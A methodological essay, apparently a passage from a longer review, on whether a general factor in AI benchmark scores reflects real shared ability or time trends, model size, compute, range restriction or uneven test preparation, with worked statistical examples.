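Parallel analysis also works badly when the first factor is very large. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) calls this problem shadowing. Shuffling a column destroys its correlations but keeps all its variance, including the part that came from the dominant factor. The random tables therefore contain too much noise, which makes the thresholds for later factors too high. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) similarly describes existing versions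 of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

In Zhu's data, the first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven, whereas in the random tables all 12 units are spread across the components. If the remaining 2.47 units were noise spread evenly over the benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance would be only about 0.4. The observed second eigenvalue, 0.91, is more than twice that, so the single-factor result may be an artefact of shadowing.

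To counter shadowing, Dobriban and Owen subtract the estimated first factor and look for further factors in what is left. Subtraction can keep too many factors, however, and they believed that both it and the ordinary method did so on a set of human genetic data. A third version, with a higher threshold meant to keep only factors that make the estimates more accurate, seemed more accurate there but conservative. With only twelve benchmarks and noise that varies between them, one peculiar benchmark, such as CritPt, could also produce a sizeable second component that no other benchmark shares.

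### What a new benchmark adds

The second step of Zhu's protocol would wrongly fail a benchmark of a completely new ability, because it tests whether several factors from the existing benchmarks predict the new one better than the existing benchmarks' average does. If they do, the new benchmark measures more than general capability, but the existing benchmarks already cover whatever the extra factors help predict. For example, three factors from the other benchmarks predict GDPval scores with an R² of 0.88, so at most 12% of the variance in those scores is new to a linear prediction, and some of that is noise.

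A more direct approach is to measure how much of a benchmark's scores the other benchmarks cannot predict. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, did this for 51 models and twelve benchmarks of spatial reasoning and robotics. They predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, leaving out one model at a time. The R² ranged from 0.32 for RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, to 0.73 for Where2Place, a test of pointing to locations in images. They treat the unexplained remainder as a benchmark's uniqueness, but acknowledge that noise can also make a benchmark hard to predict.

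A small sample can badly inflate uniqueness calculated this way. EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations, has a uniqueness of 54%, even though it ranks models very similarly to CV-Bench, another benchmark in the set (rank correlation 0.88). Checking the closest single benchmark as well as the combined prediction can reveal such cases.

Noise is easier to deal with because the benchmark's builders can measure it. If they split the questions into two equivalent versions, the correlation between the versions estimates the share of variance that is not noise. If that correlation were 0.95 for two full-length versions of GDPval, then 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07, or 7% of its variance, would be neither noise nor predicted by the other benchmarks.

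The prediction step should also account for release date, which Zhu's comparison only partly does. Both the average and the factors come from raw scores, which include the trend. Some of the gain from extra factors could arise because benchmarks began to rise at different times, and several factors can capture those differences while one average cannot. Using date residuals for every benchmark would remove most of this advantage. A simpler check would be to add the date to both sets of predictors, since Zhu added it only to the three factors.

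Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the effect of general capability instead of release date. They estimated capability from the same models' scores on nine benchmarks outside robotics and spatial reasoning. The average rank correlation among their twelve benchmarks fell from 0.487 to 0.250. Removing general capability sets a stricter standard for a new benchmark than removing the date trend, because it also removes differences in general ability between models released at the same time. For the same reason, this method can't show whether a general factor exists apart from the trend.

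A recent claim about creativity would be a good case for the full procedure. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, combined 67 sets of creative tasks into six domains, such as humour and storytelling, and tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance, and they describe it as related to general knowledge and reasoning but separable from them. If release date explained half the variance in each domain and the domains shared nothing else, the first component would still explain 58% of the total variance. To test whether creativity is separable, one would add benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to the battery, detrend all the scores, and measure how much of the reliable variance in creativity scores those benchmarks don't predict.

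## Comparing only models released close together

Regressing scores on release date requires an assumption about the shape of the trend. An analyst can avoid most of that assumption by comparing only models from a release window so short that average scores hardly change. Psychologists who study ageing do much the same when they test a narrow age cohort. In the earlier example with eight invented models, the four models from each year form one window, and the correlation of 0.80 disappears within each window.

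A short release window contains few models, and those models may have similar abilities. Either problem can distort the first component as badly as the trend does.

### Four ways to compare contemporaries

With **fixed windows**, the analyst divides the timeline at set dates and computes a separate correlation matrix for each window. Comparing the matrices shows whether the general factor changes over time, but the result can depend on the boundaries, so the analyst should set them before looking at the correlations.

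Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, split 53 models at October 2024 to check that older models were not driving their results. They ran every model themselves on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. In both halves, benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, correlated about as strongly with each other as with benchmarks of other capabilities. The average difference in rank correlation was −0.01 among the 27 older models and 0.00 among the 26 newer ones. Eight of the paper's nine main results held in both halves, and the ninth kept its sign but became too imprecise to rule out zero. The halves cover too long a period to remove the trend, since the newer one runs from October 2024 to at least September 2025. But a trend tends to raise average correlations both within and between capabilities, so it affects the difference between the two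 averages less than it affects either one.

**Rolling windows** have a fixed length and move forward in small steps, such as a month at a time. They can reveal gradual change, but neighbouring windows share most of their models, so a smooth curve contains much less evidence than its number of points suggests. Brain-imaging researchers use the same technique, which they call sliding windows, to track correlations between brain regions. *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* found that 79% of the recent studies it surveyed used sliding windows, and it lists sampling error among the causes of apparent change. *Alzheimer Classification Using a Minimum Spanning Tree of High-Order Functional Network* cites a warning that a correlation can change suddenly just because one influential data point has dropped out. In a window of seven models, almost any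 model can have that much influence.

**Pooled windows** combine the data from every window into one correlation matrix. The analyst subtracts each window's mean from its scores and calculates the correlations from all the remainders together. The remainders estimate the average covariance among models in the same window, which is the first term in the law of total covariance. Subtracting the means is equivalent to regressing the scores on period dummies, so it does not remove progress within a window. Pooling gives one correlation for each pair of benchmarks even if the correlations differ between windows, and windows with a wider spread of scores have more influence on it.

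**Close pairs** avoid the boundaries of fixed date windows, so a model from 31 March can be compared with one from 1 April. The analyst lists every pair of models released within, say, three months of each other and subtracts one model's scores from the other's. The correlation between the maths and coding differences is the sum of their products divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. The mean is not subtracted, because the order of the models in a pair is arbitrary. If release dates are evenly spread, a limit of h months leaves as much of the trend as a window of 1.4h months, so a three-month limit is equivalent to a window of just over four months. Each model appears in many pairs, so confidence intervals should come from resampling models or model families, not pairs.

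### Why a growing window keeps the trend

Krakauer also used an expanding window, which starts with the oldest models and adds the others one at a time in order of release. No model leaves the window, so the range of release dates can only grow, and the trend's contribution grows with it. On four benchmarks (the main battery without GPQA Diamond), the first component's share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, which is the raw share for the whole dataset because the last window includes all 22 models.

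Krakauer acknowledges that the early models hide later changes, but still draws three conclusions from the expanding windows, all of them weak.

One claim is that the factor structure changed in early 2024, based on a change-point test on the first component's share of variance (p = 0.004). The test compares the real sequence of shares with random reorderings of it. Successive windows have all but one model in common, so the real sequence would be smoother than the reorderings even if the structure had not changed. Krakauer notes this overlap and adds that the test does not separate a trend from a structural change.

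The second conclusion is that the first component changed direction, but the change is within the sampling error. The component rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the five-benchmark window, which Krakauer calls the most consequential result. Leaving out one model at a time moved the component by 1.9 degrees on average. The jackknife, a standard way of turning such shifts into a standard error, multiplies them by about √(19 − 1), which gives a standard error of at least 8 degrees.

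The third concerns the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, if one component has all the variance, to the number of benchmarks, if the variance is spread evenly. Krakauer reports that it rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on five benchmarks as reasoning models entered the window. The 1.9 can't be right for the final window, because the first component has 90% of the variance there, which limits the ratio to at most 1 / 0.90² = 1.23. The paper gives 1.23 elsewhere for the same 19 models.

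### Krakauer's results by period

The stronger evidence for a change comes from separate periods, which Krakauer defined by the main approach to building models at the time. The table gives the results for four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First-component share | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
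| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

In the two middle periods, enough models had GPQA Diamond scores to repeat the analysis with all five benchmarks. The share was 92% in the first of these periods and 77% in the second, with seven models in each.

Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of the general factor. Until early 2024, developers all used larger networks and more data, so models differed mainly in how far their developers had taken this approach. Then developers began to specialise, with reasoning models, tool use, extra training on code and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input. According to Krakauer, the shared trend cannot explain the 15-point fall, because there is almost no trend within a six-month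 period.

The published second eigenvalues are too large because of a scaling error. The calculation divides by n, the number of models, when standardising each column, but by n − 1 when computing the correlation matrix. This multiplies every eigenvalue by n / (n − 1), which matters little with 22 models but a lot with three or four. The paper's appendix uses the correct scale and gives 0.24 instead of 0.28 for the second period. The first-component shares are unaffected because they are ratios of eigenvalues, so the error cancels.

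The correction matters for the Kaiser rule, which counts factors with eigenvalues above 1. In the published results, the earliest and latest periods both appear to have a second factor, but after the correction only the latest does. That period has only four models, which can produce at most three components. Their eigenvalues must average 1.33, so a second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable. Krakauer calls the second factor suggestive and says that four models cannot confirm it.

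### The first component in very small samples

The first component tends to look large when there are few models. *Be careful with your principal components* (Björklund, 2019) points out that the eigenvalues of a sample correlation matrix decrease even when the variables have no structure. The decrease is steeper when there are fewer models. The table converts the thresholds from Krakauer's parallel analysis into shares of variance.

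| Models | Benchmarks | Share that random data exceed 5% of the time | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 45% | 93% |
| 19 | 5 | 41% | 90% |
| 8 | 4 | 61% | 92% |
| 7 | 4 | 64% | 80% |
| 7 | 5 | 58% | 91% and 77% |

(The 91% is the figure given above as 92%. The first eigenvalue in the appendix is 4.57 out of 5.)

In both periods with five benchmarks, the first component exceeds the 58% threshold, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This is evidence that the general factor is more than a trend across several years.

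We can learn very little from the earliest and latest periods. With three models and four benchmarks, random scores would give the first component an average share of about 72%, compared with the 79% observed in the earliest period. With four models, the average would be a little over 60%, compared with 64% in the latest period. The latest period's mean correlation of 0.43 is slightly more informative, because random scores from four models would give a mean of zero with a standard deviation of 0.24. This correlation is a hint of a general factor, but the 64% share is not evidence that the factor had weakened by then.

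### Did specialisation cause the fall?

The case for a decline therefore depends on the fall from 92% to 77% with five benchmarks. The fall from 92% to 80% with four benchmarks adds little evidence, because it comes from nearly the same models and scores.

Krakauer's argument doesn't account for the lengths of the two periods, 13 months for the first and six for the second. If release dates are evenly spread, a linear trend adds (13/6)² = 4.7 times as much variance in the first period as in the second. MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, so the trend alone would give them a standard deviation of 10.6 points in the first period and 4.9 in the second.

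The difference in length between the two periods explains more of the fall if contemporaries' scores vary less. Suppose that the standard deviation of contemporaries' scores on MATH is 15 points, and that the trend is equally strong relative to the spread on the other benchmarks. The trend then accounts for 33% of the variance in the 13-month period and 10% in the six-month one. By the earlier formula for shares before and after detrending, the 77% share in the six-month period corresponds to 75% without the trend. If the share without the trend were also 75% in the 13-month period, the share with the trend would be 83%. The difference in length would then explain about 6 points of the 15-point fall.

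Chance could explain the rest. Krakauer compared each share with random data, but did not test the two shares against each other. If the benchmarks within each period are about equally correlated, the 95% interval is roughly 78% to 98% for the first period and 53% to 95% for the second. The intervals overlap widely, and the shares differ by just over one standard error. A direct test would standardise the scores within each period, reassign the 14 models to two groups of seven, and count how often the shares differ by at least as much as they do in the real data. A computer can try all 3,432 ways to divide the models.

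Krakauer also notes that detrending all 19 models gives 77%, the same share as in the second period, and takes this as a sign that the field had already reached the lower level. But seven of those 19 models come from the first period. If the share among contemporaries was 92% for those seven and 77% for the next seven, the detrended share for all 19 should fall somewhere in between, unless the remaining five models lowered it.

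A better argument for specialisation is that MATH and GPQA Diamond seem to have become less closely related. After Krakauer removed each period's own first component, their correlation fell from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in the second. But this is one of ten pairs, and one or two unusual models out of seven could produce the drop. In the newer half of the larger sample that Desai and colleagues analysed, benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly than benchmarks of different capabilities, which gives no sign of specialisation between broad capabilities. However, they classed both MATH and GSM8K as reasoning, so their comparison could miss a split between hard and easy mathematics.

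### When models become more alike

Even a statistically significant fall in the share might not reflect specialisation, because correlations also fall when the models in a sample differ less in overall ability. This effect is called range restriction.

Suppose that every benchmark score is the sum of a model's ability and a part specific to that benchmark, and that the specific part has a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 4, any two benchmarks correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the first principal component of five benchmarks explains 84% of the variance in standardized scores. If the variance of ability is only 1 in a later window, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the share explained falls to 60%, even though an extra point of ability still adds one point to every benchmark score.

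The same effect could account for Krakauer's whole result. The shares in the two periods imply average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. If the specific variances stayed the same, the standard deviation of ability would have to fall by 45% to produce this change. A fall that large is plausible. The first period includes both Llama 2 70B and GPT-4, which score 0 and 58 on a scale from the weakest of the 19 models (0) to the strongest (100). Average scores then rose from 59% in the first period to 80% in the second, which left less room for models to differ. If this explanation is right, the general factor weakened because models became more alike in overall ability, which is nearly the opposite of specialisation.

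An analyst can distinguish the two explanations by measuring how much the gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks varies across models. In the example, subtracting one score from the other cancels out ability, so the gap has a variance of 2 in both windows. Under specialisation, the gaps would vary more in the later window. The scores have to stay on the same scale, because standardising each window separately would hide the change. Benchmarks near their ceiling are unsuitable for this check because the ceiling also shrinks the gaps.

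In real data on coding agents, a change in spread looked like a change in structure. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated the participation ratio for the pass/fail results of 134 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The ratio fell by 28% as the agents' average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, which made the benchmark appear to measure fewer things. The decline disappeared when they repeated the analysis on only the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20% between early and late agents.

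Windows based on scores instead of dates create range restriction of their own. Sha and Zhao ranked 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by overall score and moved a window of 500 models along the ranking. The participation ratio fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 at the top. But all the models in a window have similar totals, so a model that is stronger than its neighbours on one benchmark has to be weaker on others. When Sha and Zhao gave every benchmark the same variance within each window, the decline became steeper. That rules out differences in scale between the benchmarks as the cause, but the rescaling does not undo range restriction, because multiplying a benchmark's scores by a constant leaves their correlations with other benchmarks unchanged.

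### Correcting for range restriction

Researchers who study admissions tests routinely face this problem, because they can compare test results with later grades only for the students who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites Cyril Burt's complaint about the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it has selected. Selection can also reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a curated set of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones.

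The standard corrections depend on how the selection worked. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct selection on the test itself, known as Thorndike's Case 2, from selection on some third variable, known as Case 3. The formula for Case 2 is

corrected r = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

where u is the test's standard deviation among all applicants divided by its standard deviation among those selected. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same at every score.

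Using the formula for the wrong case gives the wrong correlation. In the example above, the variance of each benchmark falls from 5 to 2, so u² = 2.5. The formula raises the correlation from 0.5 to only 0.67, although the true value in the wider sample is 0.8. It assumes that models were selected by their scores on one benchmark, but here the models in the narrower sample differ less in ability itself.

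Case 3 looks more suitable, since a release window selects models on a third variable, the release date. But if the analyst uses the full range of dates as the target, the correction restores the trend that the window was meant to remove. The same applies to Lawley's method, which corrects a whole battery of tests at once. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* used this method with the variances and covariances of all medical school applicants as the target. That target suits admissions researchers because they want to know about everyone who applied. The full set of AI models is a poor target because much of the spread in their scores comes from release dates.

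It is more sensible to adjust the correlations in every window to the same spread of ability among contemporaries. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 and a total variance of 2 imply a specific variance of 1. Setting the variance of ability back to 4 then gives the correct correlation of 0.8. This works only if the specific variance is constant, which is doubtful when scores are near a ceiling. No correction can make up for a tiny sample either, so with seven models it is probably better to report the uncorrected correlations and standard deviations together.

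### How long a window should be

Brain-imaging researchers balance the same two risks. *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting‐state fMRI* explains that short time windows track rapid changes better but add spurious fluctuations, and that most studies have settled on windows of 30 to 60 seconds. Comparisons of AI models have no such convention, but an analyst can estimate both risks in advance.

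If average scores rise by g points a year, contemporaries have a standard deviation of σ points, and a window lasts T years, the trend's share of the variance is

D = g²T² / (12σ² + g²T²)

The table uses the figures from the MATH example, 34 points a year and a standard deviation of 15. It assumes 14 models a year, the rate at which models with complete scores appeared in Krakauer's second five-benchmark period. The last column gives the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.7.

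| Window | Variance due to the trend | Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 |
| 6 months | 10% | 7 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 12 months | 30% | 14 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| 24 months | 63% | 28 | 0.44 to 0.85 |

No single window is satisfactory. With a six-month window, the trend is tolerable but the interval includes zero. Widening the window to two years makes the interval usable, but most of the variance then comes from the trend.

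Pooling windows avoids much of this dilemma. Four consecutive six-month windows, each with its own mean subtracted, contain 28 models and give an interval of 0.42 to 0.86, while the trend still accounts for only 10% of the variance. Regressing the pooled remainders on the date within each window, with one slope per benchmark, would remove most of that 10%. This combines the two methods, and it assumes a linear trend only within each six-month window. For a dataset like Krakauer's, it is better than analyzing periods separately, unless the goal is to test whether the general factor has changed, which needs many more models per window.

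The analyst should also try windows of half and twice the chosen length and move the boundaries by a month or two. If the mean correlation rises steadily with window length, the trend is probably still contributing to it. If the correlation jumps when a boundary moves, one or two models are probably responsible.

Large public leaderboards have enough models that a comparison can be limited to those released within a short window. Ilić and Gignac's sample already comes close to such a window, so a strong general factor can appear even when release dates contribute little. But the models in that sample varied widely in size, so their abilities varied far more than those of frontier models released within a few months of each other would.

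## Choosing between release date, model size and compute as the variable to remove

The corrections so far have mostly removed release date, which is only a proxy for the factors that raise scores. A model from June may beat one from January because its developer had more computing power, better data, improved algorithms or better post-training (the tuning that follows the main training run), or because the developer aimed the training at well-known benchmarks. Whether to remove release date depends on how these factors raise scores and on what the analysis is for. For some purposes, model size or training compute is a better variable to remove.

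### Is release date a confounder?

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither affects the other. If maths and coding scores rise because separate teams work on each skill, as in the earlier example, time is a confounder, and removing it shows that the two skills are unrelated.

If extra compute raises a general ability each year instead, release date affects scores through that ability, so removing date discards real progress. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. Both cases probably hold in part, and the proportions can't be determined from benchmark scores.

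For example, suppose the scores on each benchmark have a variance of 5: 3 from the trend, 1 from differences in general ability among models released at the same time, and 1 specific to the benchmark. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8 before detrending and 1/2 = 0.5 afterwards. General ability accounts for 80% of the variance in every benchmark if the trend is growth in that ability, but only 20% if the trend comes from separate efforts. The scores and dates are the same in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two.

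Better evidence comes from experiments that change one cause at a time. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models of the same size trained on different mixtures of data, so size can't explain the correlations between benchmarks. At 240 million parameters, many of the correlations were negative, especially between commonsense benchmarks and the rest. At one billion parameters, they were more positive, particularly among science benchmarks. These models are tiny by current standards, but they show that changing only the data can improve one skill and worsen another, even if the same skills rise together across the field.

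### Progress of the field or differences between contemporaries

An analyst who wants to know whether skills rise together as the field advances should keep the trend in the data. For example, a government preparing for next year's models may ask whether progress in coding is likely to come with progress in biology. That forecast depends little on whether the past pattern came from one ability or from several budgets growing in parallel, as long as the same cause continues.

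The correlation across models is a poor measure of whether progress on different benchmarks is linked, because a hundred models from four years contain only a few independent observations of how the field moved. Comparing the yearly gains on each benchmark is more informative, since it shows whether they speed up and slow down together. If the gains changed pace together several times, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

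Analysts should remove the trend if they want to know whether, of two models released around the same time, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on another. Zhu points out that a buyer choosing between such models needs a comparison within one release window. An evaluator who infers a new model's biology skills from its coding score needs the same comparison, because the trend makes such inferences look more accurate than they are.

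### Removing model size

Before Zhu adjusted for release date, Kearns had removed model size from the scores of 4,395 open models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores cover 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and evaluating logical formulas. For each subtask, Kearns fitted the curve

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

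where n is the number of parameters and c is the score from guessing. β sets the size at which the expected score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and α sets the steepness. This is the same procedure as detrending with a logistic curve, with the logarithm of size in place of the date. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in a subtask.

| | Original scores | Size removed |
|---|---|---|
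| Mean rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| First eigenvalue | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| Factors suggested by parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

The earlier formula for equally correlated benchmarks gives a rough estimate of how much size contributes. For a fall from 0.64 to 0.48, size would have to explain (0.64 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 31% of the variance in an average subtask, which is within the range Kearns found. Size would then account for 0.31 of the original 0.64, or nearly half. The extra factor is less important because it barely passed the threshold, and Kearns kept five factors in the later models.

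The remaining correlation of 0.48 contains much of the time trend, because newer models of a given size have usually trained on more text. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Llama 2 70B, from 2023, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has only 8 billion parameters but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³. The paper found that the two models performed about equally well. Adjusting for size would therefore make the smaller model look unusually strong on many benchmarks at once, while adjusting for compute would treat the two models as nearly equal.

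### Size as a cause of capability

Subtracting size treats it as a nuisance. Kearns's main proposal, the structured capabilities model, instead assumes that size makes models more capable and that capability raises their scores. To an ordinary factor model, Kearns adds an equation for each capability:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

The estimated capabilities therefore still include the growth that comes with size. The table compares two versions of the model. Both have five capabilities and use scores on a logit scale that allows for guessing.

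| Measure of fit | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Adding size improves the AIC and BIC but slightly worsens the RMSEA and CFI, which measure how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. Any variable that shares about half its variance with the capabilities would be expected to improve the AIC by roughly as much, so the improvement confirms that size predicts capability but not that size causes it. Kearns declines to draw causal conclusions from the model.

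The results in Kearns are not strong enough to support its conclusion that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". Size explained only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor of the ordinary model. Putting the scores on the logit scale also reduced that factor's dominance, even without adjusting for size.

Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predict a held-out subtask. For each of the 19 subtasks, he estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted a regression to the weakest 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 subtasks and worse on seven.

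The difference between 1.156 and 1.473 was not significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of it comes from a single subtask, Temporal Sequences, where the errors were 5.9 and 10.1. A paired test suits the design better, because both methods predict the same subtasks, and it gives a p-value of about 0.18. The principal components ignored size but also came from untransformed scores, so even a significant difference would not have shown that including size was the reason.

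### How much of the lead is preparation?

Newer models have also had more training on the kinds of question that benchmarks contain. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. It includes ordinary methods such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training run and, unlike training on leaked test questions, is not cheating. In their causal diagram, recency affects both compute and training on the test task, compute may also affect that training, and all three affect accuracy. Removing the date affects all of these paths, so they designed an experiment that targets only training on the test task.

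They took 56 base models, which had not been through instruction or chat tuning, and compared those trained before and after November 2023 with the regression

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point on the log-compute scale where scores start to rise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

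Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared. The extra training also changed the models' rankings by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Giving only the older models extra training reproduced a lead like that of the newer ones. Changing the question format could also create or remove a lead. Newer models had no clear advantage on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format, which scores the answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. They had a large advantage when the same questions listed the options as MMLU does. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when its questions were put in the continuation format. The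 newer models were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily more knowledgeable.

Some of the trend in a battery of multiple-choice tests may therefore come from a narrow skill that helps on all of them. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test, so the newer models may have been better at maths before the others caught up. The comparison also holds compute fixed, so it is not evidence against gains from larger training runs. The newest models in it date from June 2024, before the first reasoning models.

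### Equal preparation strengthens the general factor

If practice had raised scores equally on all the benchmarks, equal preparation should weaken the correlations between them. A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing the models, and found that the correlations grew stronger.

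| | As released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First-component share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First-component share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Kendall's τ is the proportion of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the proportion they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the increase from 0.52 to 0.76 means that agreement between an average pair of benchmarks rose from 76% to 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

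This is probably because developers had prepared their models for different tasks. Uneven preparation adds benchmark-specific differences, which lower correlations, while a general increase in preparation over time raises them. The unevenness seems to have had the larger effect in this sample. The training itself probably didn't create the agreement, because ranking the base models beforehand by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025 gave much the same order as ranking them after preparation (τ = 0.78).

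The 86% share, however, comes from models released years apart, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Their scores on the first component rise with pretraining compute. Even the Qwen models differ in size by a factor of up to 28. Regressing the prepared scores on compute and date would show how much of the agreement remains among models with similar compute and release dates.

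Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, held size and pretraining nearly constant by comparing a 7-billion-parameter maths model with fine-tuned versions of it. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published scores. Wang and Heckel then trained every version on the test questions, without the answers. After a first step with one solved example, they rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Most of the lead disappeared, but a version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Post-training can therefore add something that familiarity with the task doesn't explain.

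They also found that equal preparation depends on the choice of material. When they trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, its accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by more than 16 points. Evaluators can't easily apply these methods to commercial models because some providers restrict fine-tuning.

A simpler check is possible when a benchmark's questions become public on a known date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, predicted models' scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from their scores on an older maths benchmark. They then tested whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. They found no clear sign of this across the 90 models (p = 0.15), although a modest effect remains possible. The check can detect leaked questions or training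 aimed at one benchmark, but it misses training that raises both scores equally.

### Does compute make the date unnecessary?

If newer models were better only because of larger training runs, removing compute would also remove the time trend. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested a version of this idea on leaderboard models from 2022 to March 2025. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. They fitted these ceilings to models from one period and tested them on models from the next.

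On four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more of the newer models exceeded the ceiling. Compute is therefore a better substitute for date on some benchmarks than on others. The test is fairly lenient, since a 2-point shortfall would double the share of models above the ceiling from 2% to 4%. It also concerns the best models at each level of compute, whereas detrending depends on the average.

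Parameter count is a much worse substitute. In a statistical model that includes both size and date, the estimated ceiling for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. The effect of size also grew over time on both benchmarks, so an analyst who removes size and date together should include their product in the regression to let that effect change.

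Zhang, Jin and colleagues also found that three principal components captured about 95% of the variance across the six benchmarks, and that only the first rose clearly with compute. Removing compute should therefore mainly shrink the first component, much as removing a date trend usually does.

### Missing data and overlapping variables

Analysts have little choice but to use release dates for many frontier models, because developers mostly keep parameter counts secret. Zhu used release dates for this reason. Restricting the analysis to models with published figures would favour open models and could leave out most frontier models.

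Outside estimates of compute help, but errors in them weaken the correction. If the base-10 logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the models, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two (0.3 on the same scale), regression on the estimates removes only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 74% of the variance due to compute. Pretraining compute also excludes the computation a reasoning model uses while answering.

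Where good compute figures exist, date and compute often rise together. Suppose they correlate at 0.9, and a benchmark correlates with date at 0.80 and with log compute at 0.75. If the analyst enters date first, it explains 64% of the variance, and adding compute raises that to only 64.5%. Yet compute explains 56% if it is entered first. The analyst can't tell from these data which of the two matters more.

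The overlap does much less harm to the correction itself. Residuals depend on the combined prediction, which stays the same however the regression divides it between date and compute. An analyst can therefore remove both variables without knowing their separate effects, though this adds one parameter per benchmark. The change in the general factor's share is harder to interpret. For example, Zhu found that removing both variables lowered the share by less than removing date alone.

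### Matching the variable to the purpose

| Adjustment | Differences that remain | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| None | All, including the time trend | Describing progress across the field |
| Remove release date | Size, budget, data and skill among contemporaries | Comparing models on sale at the same time |
| Remove parameter count | Amount of training text, algorithms, post-training and much of the time trend | Testing whether benchmarks share anything besides size |
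| Remove compute | Algorithms, data quality and post-training | Comparing how well developers use compute |
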